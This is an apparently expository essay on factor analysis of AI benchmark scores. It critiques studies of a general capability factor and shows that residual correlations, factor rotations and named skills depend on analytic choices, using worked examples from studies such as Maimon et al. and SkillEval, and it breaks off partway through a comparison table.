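Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked how the general factor has changed as AI models developed. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, mostly from developers' own reports. More than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval and GPQA Diamond.

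The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Its weights ranged from 0.44 to 0.46, close to the 0.447 that equal weighting would give, so it is almost a simple average. The second component accounted for 7%, with weights of 0.62 for GSM8K, 0.34 for HumanEval, 0.04 for MMLU, −0.43 for MATH and −0.56 for GPQA Diamond. These weights add up to 0.01, and their sum had to be near zero because the first component's weights were nearly equal.

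Newer models do better on everything, and this alone would produce positive correlations. Krakauer removed a straight-line trend in release date from each benchmark. The trend accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K, the lowest share, and 72% in GPQA Diamond, the highest. All ten correlations between the remaining scores were still positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first component's share fell to 77%. The formula gives the same share, (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5 = 77%. Without GPQA Diamond, he had 22 models and a detrended mean correlation of 0.75. The formula gives 81%, which matches the share he reports. The shares add no information here beyond the mean correlations. The remaining correlations do matter, because they show that steady improvement over time cannot be the whole explanation.

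Krakauer also divided the 22 models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond. The minimum shares and the rescaled eigenvalues below are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Minimum share | Reported share | Second eigenvalue, as reported | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
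| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The formula again accounts for nearly the whole result in the first three periods. Rounding could explain why the minimum is slightly above the reported share in the second period. In the last period, the correlations are more uneven and the share is seven points above the minimum.

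The rescaling is needed because the four eigenvalues must add up to 4. In the last period, 64% of 4 is 2.56, and adding 1.88 gives 4.44. Krakauer's formula divides by the number of models in one step and by one less in another, which inflates the eigenvalues when there are few models. His appendix gives the smaller values for the two middle periods. On the usual scale, the first period's second eigenvalue is below 1, so it fails the rule he used to suggest a second factor there. Three models are too few to show much anyway, because two components always account for all the variance among three points.

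Krakauer describes the general factor rising while developers were all scaling up similar models, and falling once they began to specialise. On five benchmarks, its share of the variance dropped from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, but each figure rests on seven models. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.96. An average of several correlations is less noisy, but these all come from the same seven models.

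A ceiling effect could also explain a fall. Krakauer estimates that MMLU scores level off at about 94%. As leading models approach such a ceiling, the differences between them become small and noisy, which lowers the correlations. He acknowledges that the samples are small and that the last period cannot be tested. He could run a parallel analysis in seven cases, and none supported keeping a second component.

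He emphasizes most that the first component's direction changed by 6.4 degrees when he added DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark analysis. He calls this a rotation, but it is a change in the estimated weights, unrelated to the free choice of axes that factor analysts call rotation. The change is also small, since two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Dropping GPT-4 from the 19 models would move the component by more than three degrees.

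### Correlations left over after the first component

Krakauer then removed the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the mean was −0.24. He interprets this as suppression, in which the general factor masks trade-offs between specialised abilities, and writes that capability on one dimension "comes at the expense of another".

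A mean of about −0.25 was unavoidable. Suppose the first component has equal weights on K benchmarks. Removing it then means subtracting an AI model's average standardised score from each of its K scores, so the K residuals add up to zero for every model. A total that is always zero has no variance. But the variance of a total is the sum of the K variances and the K(K − 1) covariances, so the covariances must be negative enough to cancel the variances. If the residuals vary by the same amount, their average correlation is

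−1/(K − 1)

For five benchmarks this is −0.25, the lowest average correlation that any five variables can have, since a lower one would give the sum of the standardized variables a negative variance. Krakauer's paper does not include this calculation.

He expected that if a single factor explained all the correlations, the residuals would be near zero with random signs. That holds for a common factor model, where the analyst subtracts from each correlation only the part that the factor implies. A principal component also takes in some of each benchmark's unique variance, so the residuals need not be near zero. For example, if five benchmarks share only one common factor and every pair correlates at 0.8, removing the first principal component leaves all ten residual correlations at exactly −0.25. By Krakauer's reading, these benchmarks would show more suppression than his own data.

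In the invented table, mathematics and reading correlate at 0.32. Removing the first component changes this correlation to −0.62 and leaves the two benchmarks within each subject correlated at 0.24. The average across all pairs is then −0.33, as the formula requires for four benchmarks. The negative sign is misleading, because nothing in the example makes an AI model worse at reading when it improves at mathematics.

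Other sciences have encountered the same problem. Brain-imaging researchers often remove the average signal of the whole brain before correlating its regions. According to *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, an influential 2005 study described two large brain networks with opposed activity but did not address the effect of this step, and two 2009 papers gave opposite advice about using it. *Functional connections between and within brain subnetworks under resting-state* cites Murphy's warning that the step inserts artificial negative correlations, but also cites later evidence that some of the opposed activity is reproducible. In radio astronomy, *Mitigating oscillatory systematics in MeerKLASS L-band H i intensity maps* (2026) includes a worked example in which removing two components from pure noise creates correlations. A negative residual correlation can therefore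 be real, but finding one is not evidence of a real effect if the analysis would have produced it anyway.

Residual correlations are best compared with their forced average, here −0.25, rather than with zero. In Krakauer's data, the residual correlations between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) are far above that average, which suggests that hard mathematics goes with hard science and school arithmetic with coding. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (−0.80) is far below it. MMLU's four residual correlations (0.01, −0.15, −0.35 and −0.40) average −0.22, about what any benchmark without an especially close link to another would have, although Krakauer calls MMLU isolated.

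The detrended correlations support the two pairs, and their average is not forced to any value because no component has been subtracted. GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90 and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.47. These correlations come from the same 19 models, so they are not an independent replication.

Krakauer's comparison across periods is weaker. On four benchmarks, four of the six pairs had a negative residual correlation in both the second and third periods, and he concludes that the trade-offs are real features of the models. But the residual correlations among four benchmarks are forced to average −0.33, so negative correlations would tend to recur in any two periods. On five benchmarks, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. With seven models in each period, it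 is hard to know whether the pairing weakened or was never as strong as it seemed.

### Changing the set of benchmarks

The first component depends only on the correlations among the chosen benchmarks, so a different choice of benchmarks gives a different component. Adding a third mathematics benchmark to the invented table, with the same correlations as the other two, changes the weights from 0.50 each to 0.48 for each mathematics benchmark and 0.39 for each reading benchmark. On the original four benchmarks, an AI model that is one standard deviation above average in mathematics and average in reading scores 1.00 on the first component, as does a model with the opposite profile. On five, the model that is stronger in mathematics scores 1.45 and the other 0.78, although neither model has changed.

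With ten mathematics benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, mathematics has 94% of the first component's squared weight, and the component explains 62% of the variance, up from 58% in the original table. So a component can explain more of the variance while becoming less general. Public leaderboards have no rule for how many benchmarks each subject should have, and some subjects are easier to write tests for than others.

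Krakauer's paper contains a real example. HumanEval's weight is about 0.45 on the five benchmarks and 0.20 when MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is added. He takes the drop as a sign that models now leave procedural work to tools, which has changed what general ability means. But HumanEval and MMLU-Pro correlate at only 0.04, and only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks, ten fewer than on the five. Adding MMLU-Pro and losing those ten models could lower HumanEval's weight without any change in how models work.

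Dropping benchmarks that load weakly on a factor can also raise the share of variance it explains. In one of Shalizi's examples, a single factor accounted for 56% of the variance in five variables, one of which had a low loading. A researcher who believed in the factor might discard that variable as a poor measure of it. When Shalizi did so, the share rose to 68%. The numbers were random, so the increase came entirely from dropping the variable.

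Holm and colleagues repeated their factor analysis on four other sets of scores. The first factor's share was 97% for six English benchmarks on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, 88% for eight Danish tasks from another collection, 77% for all 24 tasks in that collection, and 78% for a shorter version of HELM. Parallel analysis kept two factors in all four sets, but only one for their own Danish benchmark. It kept a second factor for the OpenLLM scores even though their first factor was the most dominant, but those scores cover 2,859 models, enough to distinguish even a very small second factor from noise.

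Studies of language models disagree on the number of factors, which the *ADELE technical blog*, on a method for evaluating AI systems, takes as a sign that these studies have not met the preconditions for factor analysis. One precondition is a set of tests broad enough to cover most relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI models may need different tests.

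## Why the axes of a factor solution can be rotated freely

Even with a broad enough set of tests and a settled number of factors, the direction of the factors would still be undetermined, because rotating them leaves the correlations unchanged.

### The algebra

The common factor model is x = Λf + e. Take any table of numbers T with m rows and m columns that has an inverse, which is another table T⁻¹ that undoes its effect. Multiplying by T and then by T⁻¹ changes nothing, so

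Λf = (ΛT)(T⁻¹f)

The right-hand side also has the form of a factor model, with loadings ΛT and factors T⁻¹f, which are mixtures of the old factors. The unique factors e stay the same. Both versions therefore give every AI model the same scores.

The implied correlations cannot differ either. If the old factors have the correlation table Φ, the new ones have T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)', and

(ΛT)(T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)')(ΛT)' + Ψ = ΛΦΛ' + Ψ

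because every T sits next to its own inverse and cancels. This holds for the true correlations as well as for estimates of them, so testing more AI models would not help. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) gives the same derivation for uncorrelated factors and concludes that the factor model fixes only the space that the factors span, meaning the set of all their mixtures. For two factors, this space is a plane, and any two different directions in the plane can serve as the axes.

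### Counting the free angles

T has m² entries. If the factors must stay uncorrelated and keep a variance of 1, T can only turn the axes rigidly or reflect them. Each of its m columns must then have length 1, and each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of columns must be at right angles. Subtracting these conditions from m² leaves

m(m − 1)/2

free angles. That is 1 angle for two factors, 3 for three, 10 for the five factors that Kearns kept, and 28 for eight. A single factor has none, and only its sign is arbitrary. Analyses that report one factor therefore avoid the problem of rotation, although they have other problems.

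If the factors may correlate, only their variances are fixed, and m² − m entries remain free, which is 2 for two factors and 56 for eight. According to Peeters, m² − m is also the minimum number of extra restrictions needed to fix the axes.

A computer program has to report one set of loadings, so it adds restrictions that give the calculation a single answer. In maximum likelihood estimation, the usual restrictions are that the factors are uncorrelated and that ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ is diagonal. The second restriction means that, for any two factors, the product of each benchmark's two loadings, divided by its unique variance, sums to zero over all the benchmarks. Münch, van de Wiel and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-supervised empirical Bayes group-regularized factor regression*, write that this condition has no apparent interpretation, and *Pathophysiological Domains Underlying the Metabolic Syndrome* (2016)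 describes such restrictions as arbitrary.

### Three descriptions of the invented table

In the invented table, each mathematics benchmark has loadings of (0.8, 0.2) on two independent skills, and each reading benchmark has loadings of (0.2, 0.8). Suppose we rotate both axes by 45° and reverse the sign of one so that mathematics loads positively on it. Each mathematics benchmark then has loadings of (0.8 + 0.2)/√2 = 0.71 and (0.8 − 0.2)/√2 = 0.42 on the two new factors, and each reading benchmark has loadings of 0.71 and −0.42. All four benchmarks now load equally on a general factor, and the second factor contrasts mathematics with reading.

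If the axes don't have to be at right angles, we can rotate each one 14° towards the other. Each benchmark then loads √0.68 = 0.82 on its own pair's factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.32/0.68 = 0.47.

| | Independent skills | General factor and contrast | Correlated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of a mathematics benchmark | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.71 and 0.42 | 0.82 and 0 |
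| Loadings of a reading benchmark | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.71 and −0.42 | 0 and 0.82 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Implied correlation within a subject | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Implied correlation across subjects | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32 | 0.68 × 0.47 = 0.32 |
| Share of variance, each factor | 34% and 34% | 50% and 18% | 42% each, with overlap |
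| Share of variance, both together | 68% | 68% | 68% |

All three fit perfectly, but they support different statements about AI models. On the first description, ability in mathematics is uncorrelated with ability in reading, and the benchmarks correlate across subjects only because each depends to some extent on both skills. On the second, which has a general factor and a contrast, one ability raises every score and AI models also specialise in mathematics or reading. On the third, each benchmark tests a single skill, and AI models with more of one skill tend to have more of the other.

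So the table cannot show whether the two skills are related. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) makes the general point that an analyst can always set the correlations between factors to zero and absorb them into the loadings.

In this example, the general factor and the contrast happen to satisfy the restriction that programs add for maximum likelihood, because all the unique variances are equal and the products of the loadings (0.71 × 0.42 twice and 0.71 × −0.42 twice) sum to zero. A researcher who published the unrotated output would report a general factor, while one who rotated it to make it easier to interpret would probably report mathematics and reading factors from the same four columns of scores.

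The choice can also change which AI model ranks higher on a skill. Suppose that, on the independent skills, AI model A has a value of 1.0 in mathematics and 0 in reading, while B has 0.9 in both, so A is ahead in mathematics. On the correlated skills, B is ahead in mathematics, with 1.09 against A's 0.97. The analyst would call the factor "mathematics" in both solutions, and both predict that B will do better on the mathematics benchmarks (0.9 against 0.8). The solutions differ in how much of B's advantage comes from reading.

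### What rotation preserves and what it changes

Rotation leaves these results alone:

- **The fitted correlations**, and with them every measure of fit. The table above has no misfit under any of the three descriptions, and a badly fitting factor model stays equally bad.
- **Each benchmark's communality and unique variance**, 0.68 and 0.32 in the example.
- **The space the factors span.** Any mixture of factors that one solution can express, the others can express too.
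- **Linear predictions of other benchmarks.** Suppose a fifth benchmark has loadings of 0.5 and 0.5 on the independent skills. Its loadings become 0.71 and 0 on the general factor and contrast, and 0.41 and 0.41 on the correlated skills. In all three cases, the predicted score of AI model A is 0.5. This requires the analyst to keep all the factors, since dropping one for simplicity throws away a different direction in each solution.

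Rotations that keep the factors uncorrelated also preserve the distance between any two AI models in the factor space.

Rotation does change the names given to factors, because it changes which benchmarks load strongly on each one. It also changes each factor's share of the variance. In the example, a factor from an uncorrelated pair can account for anything between 18% and 50% of the variance, depending on its angle. A claim such as "the first factor explains half the variance" therefore depends partly on where the analyst put the axis, but the two factors together account for 68% however the axes are rotated.

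Whether an AI model looks like a generalist or a specialist also depends on the choice of axes. A model that scores 1 on both independent skills looks balanced. On the general factor and the contrast, the same model scores 1.41 and 0, which looks lopsided.

*Inferring Covariance Structure from Multiple Data Sources via Subspace Factor Analysis* (2023) treats rotation as unimportant for estimating how variables vary together, but as an obstacle to finding interpretable factors. Researchers can therefore mostly ignore rotation when predicting benchmark scores, but not when working out what the capabilities are.

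### Principal components

Principal component analysis returns one answer apart from the signs, but its components can also be rotated. Rotating the first few leaves the variance they jointly account for unchanged and, as *A Guide for Sparse PCA* puts it, redistributes that variance. The rotated axes are no longer principal components, because the first component must by definition have the largest possible variance.

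That definition is sensible for compressing data, but abilities need not lie in the directions of greatest variance. If two independent skills with loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 had produced the invented table, principal component analysis would still return an average of the four benchmarks and a contrast between the subjects.

The convention can at least make results repeatable. *Physiological modules for generating discrete and rhythmic movements* compares principal components with varimax, a popular rule for rotating axes, on recordings of muscle activity. A clustering algorithm was used to match up the three axes across people and conditions. It mistakenly put two axes from the same movement into one cluster 3 times out of 117 for the principal components and 21 times for the varimax axes. This is some evidence that the principal components had more consistent directions in those data, but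 it does not show that they correspond to anything in the nervous system.

Repeatability depends on the eigenvalues being well separated. *Seven confluence principles* notes that if two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their two components is equally good. This applies to the last two components of the invented table, whose eigenvalues are both 0.32. When two eigenvalues are merely close, the components are uniquely defined, but small changes in the data can rotate them substantially.

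In the invented table, the first two eigenvalues, 2.32 and 1.04, are far apart. Suppose a new sample of AI models changed the correlation between the mathematics benchmarks from 0.68 to 0.73 and between the reading benchmarks from 0.68 to 0.63. The first component would turn by about 2°, and its weights would go from 0.50 on every benchmark to 0.52 for mathematics and 0.48 for reading. If the correlation across subjects had been 0.02 instead of 0.32, the eigenvalues would have been much closer, at 1.72 and 1.64. The same change would then turn the first component by 26°, from a plain average to mostly mathematics, with weights of 0.67 for mathematics and 0.23 for reading.

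Benchmark tables usually have a first eigenvalue far larger than the rest, so the first component should be fairly stable for a given set of benchmarks. Later components have small eigenvalues that can lie close together, so they may be less stable. Researchers have given these later components names such as reasoning, programming and Claudiness.

### Eight skills from 44 benchmarks

The clearest example of rotation applied to benchmark scores is *From Benchmarks to Skills*, a peer-reviewed paper by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2026), first circulated as *IQ Test for LLMs* (2025). They tested 60 instruction-tuned AI models on 44 tasks, 25 of classification and 19 of text generation, and averaged the scores for each task over three prompts. Another language model graded most of the generated text.

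Maimon and colleagues extracted the factors by principal axis factoring, which alternately re-estimates the loadings and the communalities until they stop changing. They kept eight factors, based on eigenvalues above 1 and a threshold of 85% of the variance. They then applied a varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and turns the axes so that, as far as possible, a few benchmarks load strongly on each axis and the rest load weakly.

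They named each factor by asking language models to suggest a skill based on the tasks with the largest loadings, then editing the suggestions. The eight names include general language understanding, long document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

With eight uncorrelated factors, there were 28 free angles, and varimax set all of them. Maimon and colleagues write that the loadings are determined only up to rotation and that their method aims to find the space the factors span. But they also describe the factor structure as "objectively derived", with only the labels open to interpretation. That is true of the space, but not of the eight axes or the AI models' scores on them. They checked that rewording the request to the language models gave the same skill names. This shows that the naming step is reliable once the loadings are given, but it doesn't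 test whether other loadings would have led to other names.

Several of their results would be the same under any rotation. Eight dimensions would still reproduce the scores well, and no task would have a unique variance above 0.38. Maimon and colleagues also left out one task at a time, tested 12 AI models on it, and used the factors to predict the other models' scores. The predictions correlated above 0.85 with the real scores for tasks that resemble others in the set, but were worse for tasks such as bAbI, a set of synthetic stories with questions. Rotation doesn't affect these predictions because their formula multiplies the loadings by factor scores, so T cancels as it does in the derivation. For the same reason, rotation doesn't affect the tool that estimates a new AI model's scores on all 44 tasks from only 12 of them.

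They also fitted the factors to 48 older AI models and tried to reproduce the scores of newer ones. The error was 0.10 for the older models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones, whichever axes are used. An error three or four times as large suggests that the old factors miss something in the newer models' scores. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that newer models move within an existing structure and add no new dimensions.

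Some groupings of benchmarks also survive rotation. QNLI and RTE, which both test whether one sentence follows from another, load 0.92 and 0.89 on the same factor. Whatever their loadings on the other seven factors, the model implies a correlation of at least 0.64 between them, and rotation cannot change that correlation. Groupings with lower loadings are much less secure. GPQA and a synthetic reasoning task help define the graduate-level reasoning factor with loadings of 0.68 and 0.42, but given only those two loadings, their implied correlation could be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.95.

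A tool for judging whether a new task is redundant depends partly on the choice of axes. Most of its checks, such as how well the existing factors reproduce the task's scores, give the same result after any rotation. But one check counts a task as novel if all its loadings are below 0.3. A task that loads 0.25 on each of the eight factors would count as novel, although the factors account for half its variance (8 × 0.25² = 0.5). After a suitable rotation, the same task would load 0.71 on one factor and zero on the others, and would no longer count as novel.

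The named skills depend on the choice of rotation, and so do the conclusions built on them. For example, Maimon and colleagues compare the average of the eight skill scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 13 AI models that appear in both datasets, but an average of factor scores depends on the angles and signs of the axes. The entailment factor, on which QNLI and RTE load, correlates −0.81 with the Arena rating according to a table in the appendix. Reversing its sign would fit the data equally well and would change the average. Maimon and colleagues also find no relation between the Arena rating and how uneven each AI model's eight scores are, but another rotation would give a different measure of unevenness.

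Maimon and colleagues conclude that seven of the eight skills benefit from specialised training and not from more parameters, because only the instruction-following factor correlates noticeably with size, at 0.72. If the other seven correlations were exactly zero, the axes could be rotated so that size correlated 0.72/√8 ≈ 0.25 with every factor. The sum of the squared correlations would be the same, but a researcher would now conclude that size helps slightly with every skill. The evidence is thin in any case, since the open models range only from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and the developers of the others mostly do not disclose theirs.

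Maimon and colleagues' best argument for their eight skills is that the skills are stable. When they left out 30% of the AI models at random, each factor reappeared within 14° of the original, and leaving out one task moved the factors by at most 2.4°. But before comparing two solutions, they aligned them with orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of loadings to match the other as closely as possible. They then measured principal angles, which compare the spaces that two sets of factors span, regardless of the axes within them. These tests are good evidence that the space is stable, but they could not have detected varimax producing different axes each time, because the alignment would have rotated those axes back.

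A test of the axes would repeat the varimax rotation on each subset and compare the loadings, aligning them only by reordering the factors and switching their signs. If the same eight patterns came back, this would show that varimax makes a consistent choice on these benchmarks, which is a stronger result than the published one. Another rule might still choose eight different skills just as consistently.

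## Rules for choosing the axes, and what each assumes

Every rotation fits the correlations equally well, so an analyst must add an assumption to choose one set of axes. Psychologists have mostly assumed that each test depends on only a few abilities. Others assume that they know which loadings are zero, or that abilities do not follow a normal distribution. Researchers who study AI models have used versions of these ideas, with single benchmarks or named skills as reference points.

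### Simple structure

The American psychologist Thurstone developed factor analysis with several factors in the 1930s and 1940s. According to *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026), he argued that scientifically meaningful factors should have sparse loadings. In this pattern, called simple structure, each test loads strongly on few factors and near zero on the rest. The reasoning is that a vocabulary test probably does not depend on every mental ability, so the true axes should leave many loadings at zero.

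Thurstone diagnosed simple structure by looking for "radial streaks" on graphs. Plotting each benchmark in the invented table by its loadings on the two independent skills puts the mathematics benchmarks at (0.8, 0.2) and the reading benchmarks at (0.2, 0.8). These form two streaks from the origin, 62° apart. Axes at right angles cannot follow both streaks, so the axes must be allowed to correlate. Placing one axis along each streak gives the correlated skills, whose correlation of 0.47 is the cosine of 62°.

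Computer programs replace the graph with a criterion, a number that measures how simple a table of loadings is, and search for the rotation with the best value. Oblique rotations allow the factors to correlate. One common criterion for them multiplies the squares of each benchmark's loadings on a pair of factors and adds up the products. The sum is zero if no benchmark loads on both factors. Another, the ℓ1 criterion, adds up the absolute values of all the loadings.

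| Criterion | Independent skills | General factor and contrast | Correlated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of squared loadings (lower is simpler) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute loadings (lower is simpler) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Varimax (higher is simpler) | 0.18 | 0 | not allowed |

Both oblique criteria select the correlated skills and rate the general factor with its contrast as the least simple of the three descriptions. They would do so even if a general ability and a separate tendency to specialise had produced the scores, with loadings of 0.71 and ±0.42. The correlations would be exactly those in the invented table, so the program would still return a mathematics factor and a reading factor. A general factor has no loadings near zero, so a criterion that favours loadings near zero rules it out in advance. Ilić and Gignac's bifactor model assumes the opposite by requiring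 a general factor.

### Varimax

Varimax, which Kaiser proposed in 1958, is the most popular rotation rule according to Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. Among the rotations that keep the factors uncorrelated, it chooses the one that maximises

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ((1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ²)² ]

where λⱼₖ is the loading of benchmark j on factor k and p is the number of benchmarks. The expression in the outer brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor, which is large when only a few benchmarks load strongly on it. For the independent skills, the squared loadings on each factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.04, with a variance of 0.09, so V is 0.18. For the general factor and the contrast, all four squared loadings on a factor are equal, so V is zero, its lowest possible value.

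Varimax therefore returns the independent skills from the invented table. It cannot return the correlated ones, because it always produces uncorrelated skills. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, so their eight skills had to come out uncorrelated, whether or not the underlying abilities are related.

Varimax can also miss simple loadings that exist. Suppose two independent skills produce the scores on five benchmarks. Two pure mathematics benchmarks have loadings of (0.8, 0), two pure reading benchmarks have (0, 0.8), and one benchmark of word problems has (0.8, 0.4). Maximising V turns the axes about 4.5° towards the word problems, so each pure benchmark gets a loading of about 0.06 in size on the skill where its true loading is zero. Testing more AI models would not remove this error, because it comes from the criterion.

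Cui and colleagues show that this is a general problem with smooth criteria such as varimax. In their simulation with five factors, the varimax estimates were fairly accurate but visibly off-centre. The bias can be as large as the sampling error, and its size cannot be determined from the data. This makes it hard to compute valid confidence intervals for rotated loadings. For varimax, the bias shrinks as the number of variables grows, under certain assumptions about the loadings, but benchmark tables usually have only 10 to 50 columns, so this helps little. Cui and colleagues propose a criterion with a sharp point at zero, which can recover many sparse patterns exactly.

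Their method still requires that, for every factor, the benchmarks measuring it alone outnumber any group of mixed benchmarks that draw on the factors in the same proportions. Suppose there are three benchmarks of pure mathematics, two of pure reading, and five of word problems that draw equally on both skills. The table of loadings has five zeros if the axes are mathematics and reading, but eight if they are mathematics and "word problems". Choosing the axes that give the most zeros would therefore produce a word-problem ability, and the reading benchmarks would appear to test that ability with a negative loading on mathematics. It is hard to say which AI benchmarks measure only one ability, since nearly all require a model to understand a prompt and answer in a fixed format.

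With some oblique criteria, the search can also make two axes nearly coincide, a problem Cui and colleagues call latent variable collapse. They knew of no earlier method proven to recover sparse loadings when the factors correlate.

### Zeros known in advance

Under simple structure, the data determine where the zero loadings go. A researcher can instead specify them, a remedy that Anderson and Rubin analysed in 1956. Suppose the researcher knows that Maths 1 does not depend on the reading factor and Reading 1 does not depend on the mathematics factor. Any mixing of the two factors would give at least one of these benchmarks a loading on the wrong factor. Only the signs and scale of the factors remain free, and giving each factor a variance of 1 fixes the scale.

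To fix the axes of m correlated factors, each factor needs m − 1 benchmarks that have zero loadings on it and linearly independent loadings on the other factors. That makes m² − m zeros in total, the minimum that Peeters gives.

An analyst can impose the minimum number of zeros on almost any solution without changing the fit, so those zeros cannot be tested. Extra zeros can worsen the fit, so they can be tested. In the invented table, the correlated-skills description has four zeros, two more than the minimum. They imply that the correlation of Maths 1 with Reading 1, times that of Maths 2 with Reading 2, equals the product of the other two correlations across subjects. Both products are 0.10, so the table passes. It would also pass if a general factor and a contrast had produced it, so passing shows that a description with these zeros fits the table, but not that it is the true one.

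### Factors that are not normally distributed

Correlations leave out much of the information in a score matrix. Two matrices can have the same correlations even if one contains a few AI models with extreme scores and the other has scores spread evenly around the average. Rohe and Zeng use this information to answer the classical objection that all rotations fit equally well. They credit Anderson and Rubin with showing that this is true when the factors are normally distributed. But Maxwell's theorem implies that the normal distribution is the only one for which independent factors keep the same joint distribution after any rotation. So if the factors are independent and not normal, the rotation is at least partly identifiable.

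Independent component analysis is a family of methods for finding such axes. Suppose most AI models are ordinary, a few are exceptional at mathematics, and a few others are exceptional at reading. If we plot the models' positions, the exceptional ones form streaks along the mathematics and reading axes. If some models are instead exceptional at both subjects and others are much better at one than the other, the streaks run along the general factor and the contrast. The correlations can be identical in the two cases, but the streaks differ, so these methods could detect a true general factor with a contrast, which simple structure cannot.

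Rohe and Zeng prove that principal component analysis followed by varimax estimates the true factors if they are independent and leptokurtic. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a leptokurtic variable, which usually has more extreme cases. Any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time is leptokurtic, so when Thurstone looked for sparse patterns, he was also unknowingly checking this condition.

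Their main example is a table of 300,000 newspaper articles and about 100,000 words. Independent, leptokurtic factors are plausible there because most articles have nothing to do with most topics, but much less plausible for AI models, whose abilities tend to improve together. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines what happens as the kurtosis approaches 3 or the number of factors grows, but does not settle exactly when the method succeeds. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) makes the same assumption for a new version of the method, and notes that the meaning of varimax has long been controversial.

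A few unusual models alone can also produce high kurtosis. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the published reasoning scores have a kurtosis of about 9, but nearly all of it comes from the two InstructGPT models, so those two would determine the axis.

### Anchor benchmarks

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of known zeros to AI benchmarks in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, to measure how separate skills grow with a model's size and training data. They used 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the OpenLLM Leaderboard and 285 models from 170 families. They chose four skills and tied each to an anchor benchmark that can load only on that skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) for logical and linguistic reasoning. They let the skills correlate with one another.

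Each of the four anchors has three zero loadings, which gives 12 constraints. This is exactly the minimum needed to fix the axes for four factors (m² − m = 12), so the model's fit cannot test them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints do not change how well the model fits. A zero may still be false. For example, if success on MATH depends partly on following instructions about the answer format, the skill they call mathematics includes some instruction following.

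Cai and colleagues checked their anchors with two oblique rotations, promax and ℓ1. In both, each of the four anchors loaded mainly on its own factor. Promax also suggested MATH, IFEval, ARC (school science questions) and GPQA as alternative anchors, and ℓ1 suggested MATH, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories). Refitting with either set gave similar loading patterns. This is reasonable evidence that the four directions do not depend on any one benchmark. The evidence for the factors' names is weaker, since the same direction could be called "instruction following" when IFEval anchors it and "truthfulness" when TruthfulQA does.

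The names matter because Cai and colleagues draw conclusions about the named skills. They estimate that mathematical skill depends more on the amount of training data than on the number of parameters (coefficients of 0.77 and 0.43), and that common sense depends more on parameters (0.84, against 0.38 for data). They write that changing the anchors does not affect inference about these coefficients. Mathematically, it must affect them to some degree, because the coefficients describe how the skills grow, and new axes define new skills as mixtures of the old ones. The change may be small if the new anchors lie close to the old ones. The predicted effect of data or parameters on each benchmark does not depend on the axes.

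### Skills labelled by a language model

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fixes many more zeros, at the level of single questions, or items. It uses the answers of 3,811 models to 9,523 items from MATH, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, listed the skills each item requires, and a clustering algorithm grouped the resulting 13,276 different phrases into 100 skills. This gives a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the item needs the skill and a 0 elsewhere. An item needs 1.5 skills on average. SkillEval then trains a small neural network to predict each answer only from the AI model's abilities in the skills listed for that item.

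SkillEval was compared with IRTNet, a neural network that describes each AI model by 232, 512 or 1,024 ability values with no fixed meaning. Each system was trained several times from different random starting points, and the AI models' values on each dimension were correlated between runs.

| System | Correlation between runs | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| SkillEval, 100 skills | 0.96 | 0.96 |
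| IRTNet, 232 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| IRTNet, 512 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| IRTNet, 1,024 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.10 |

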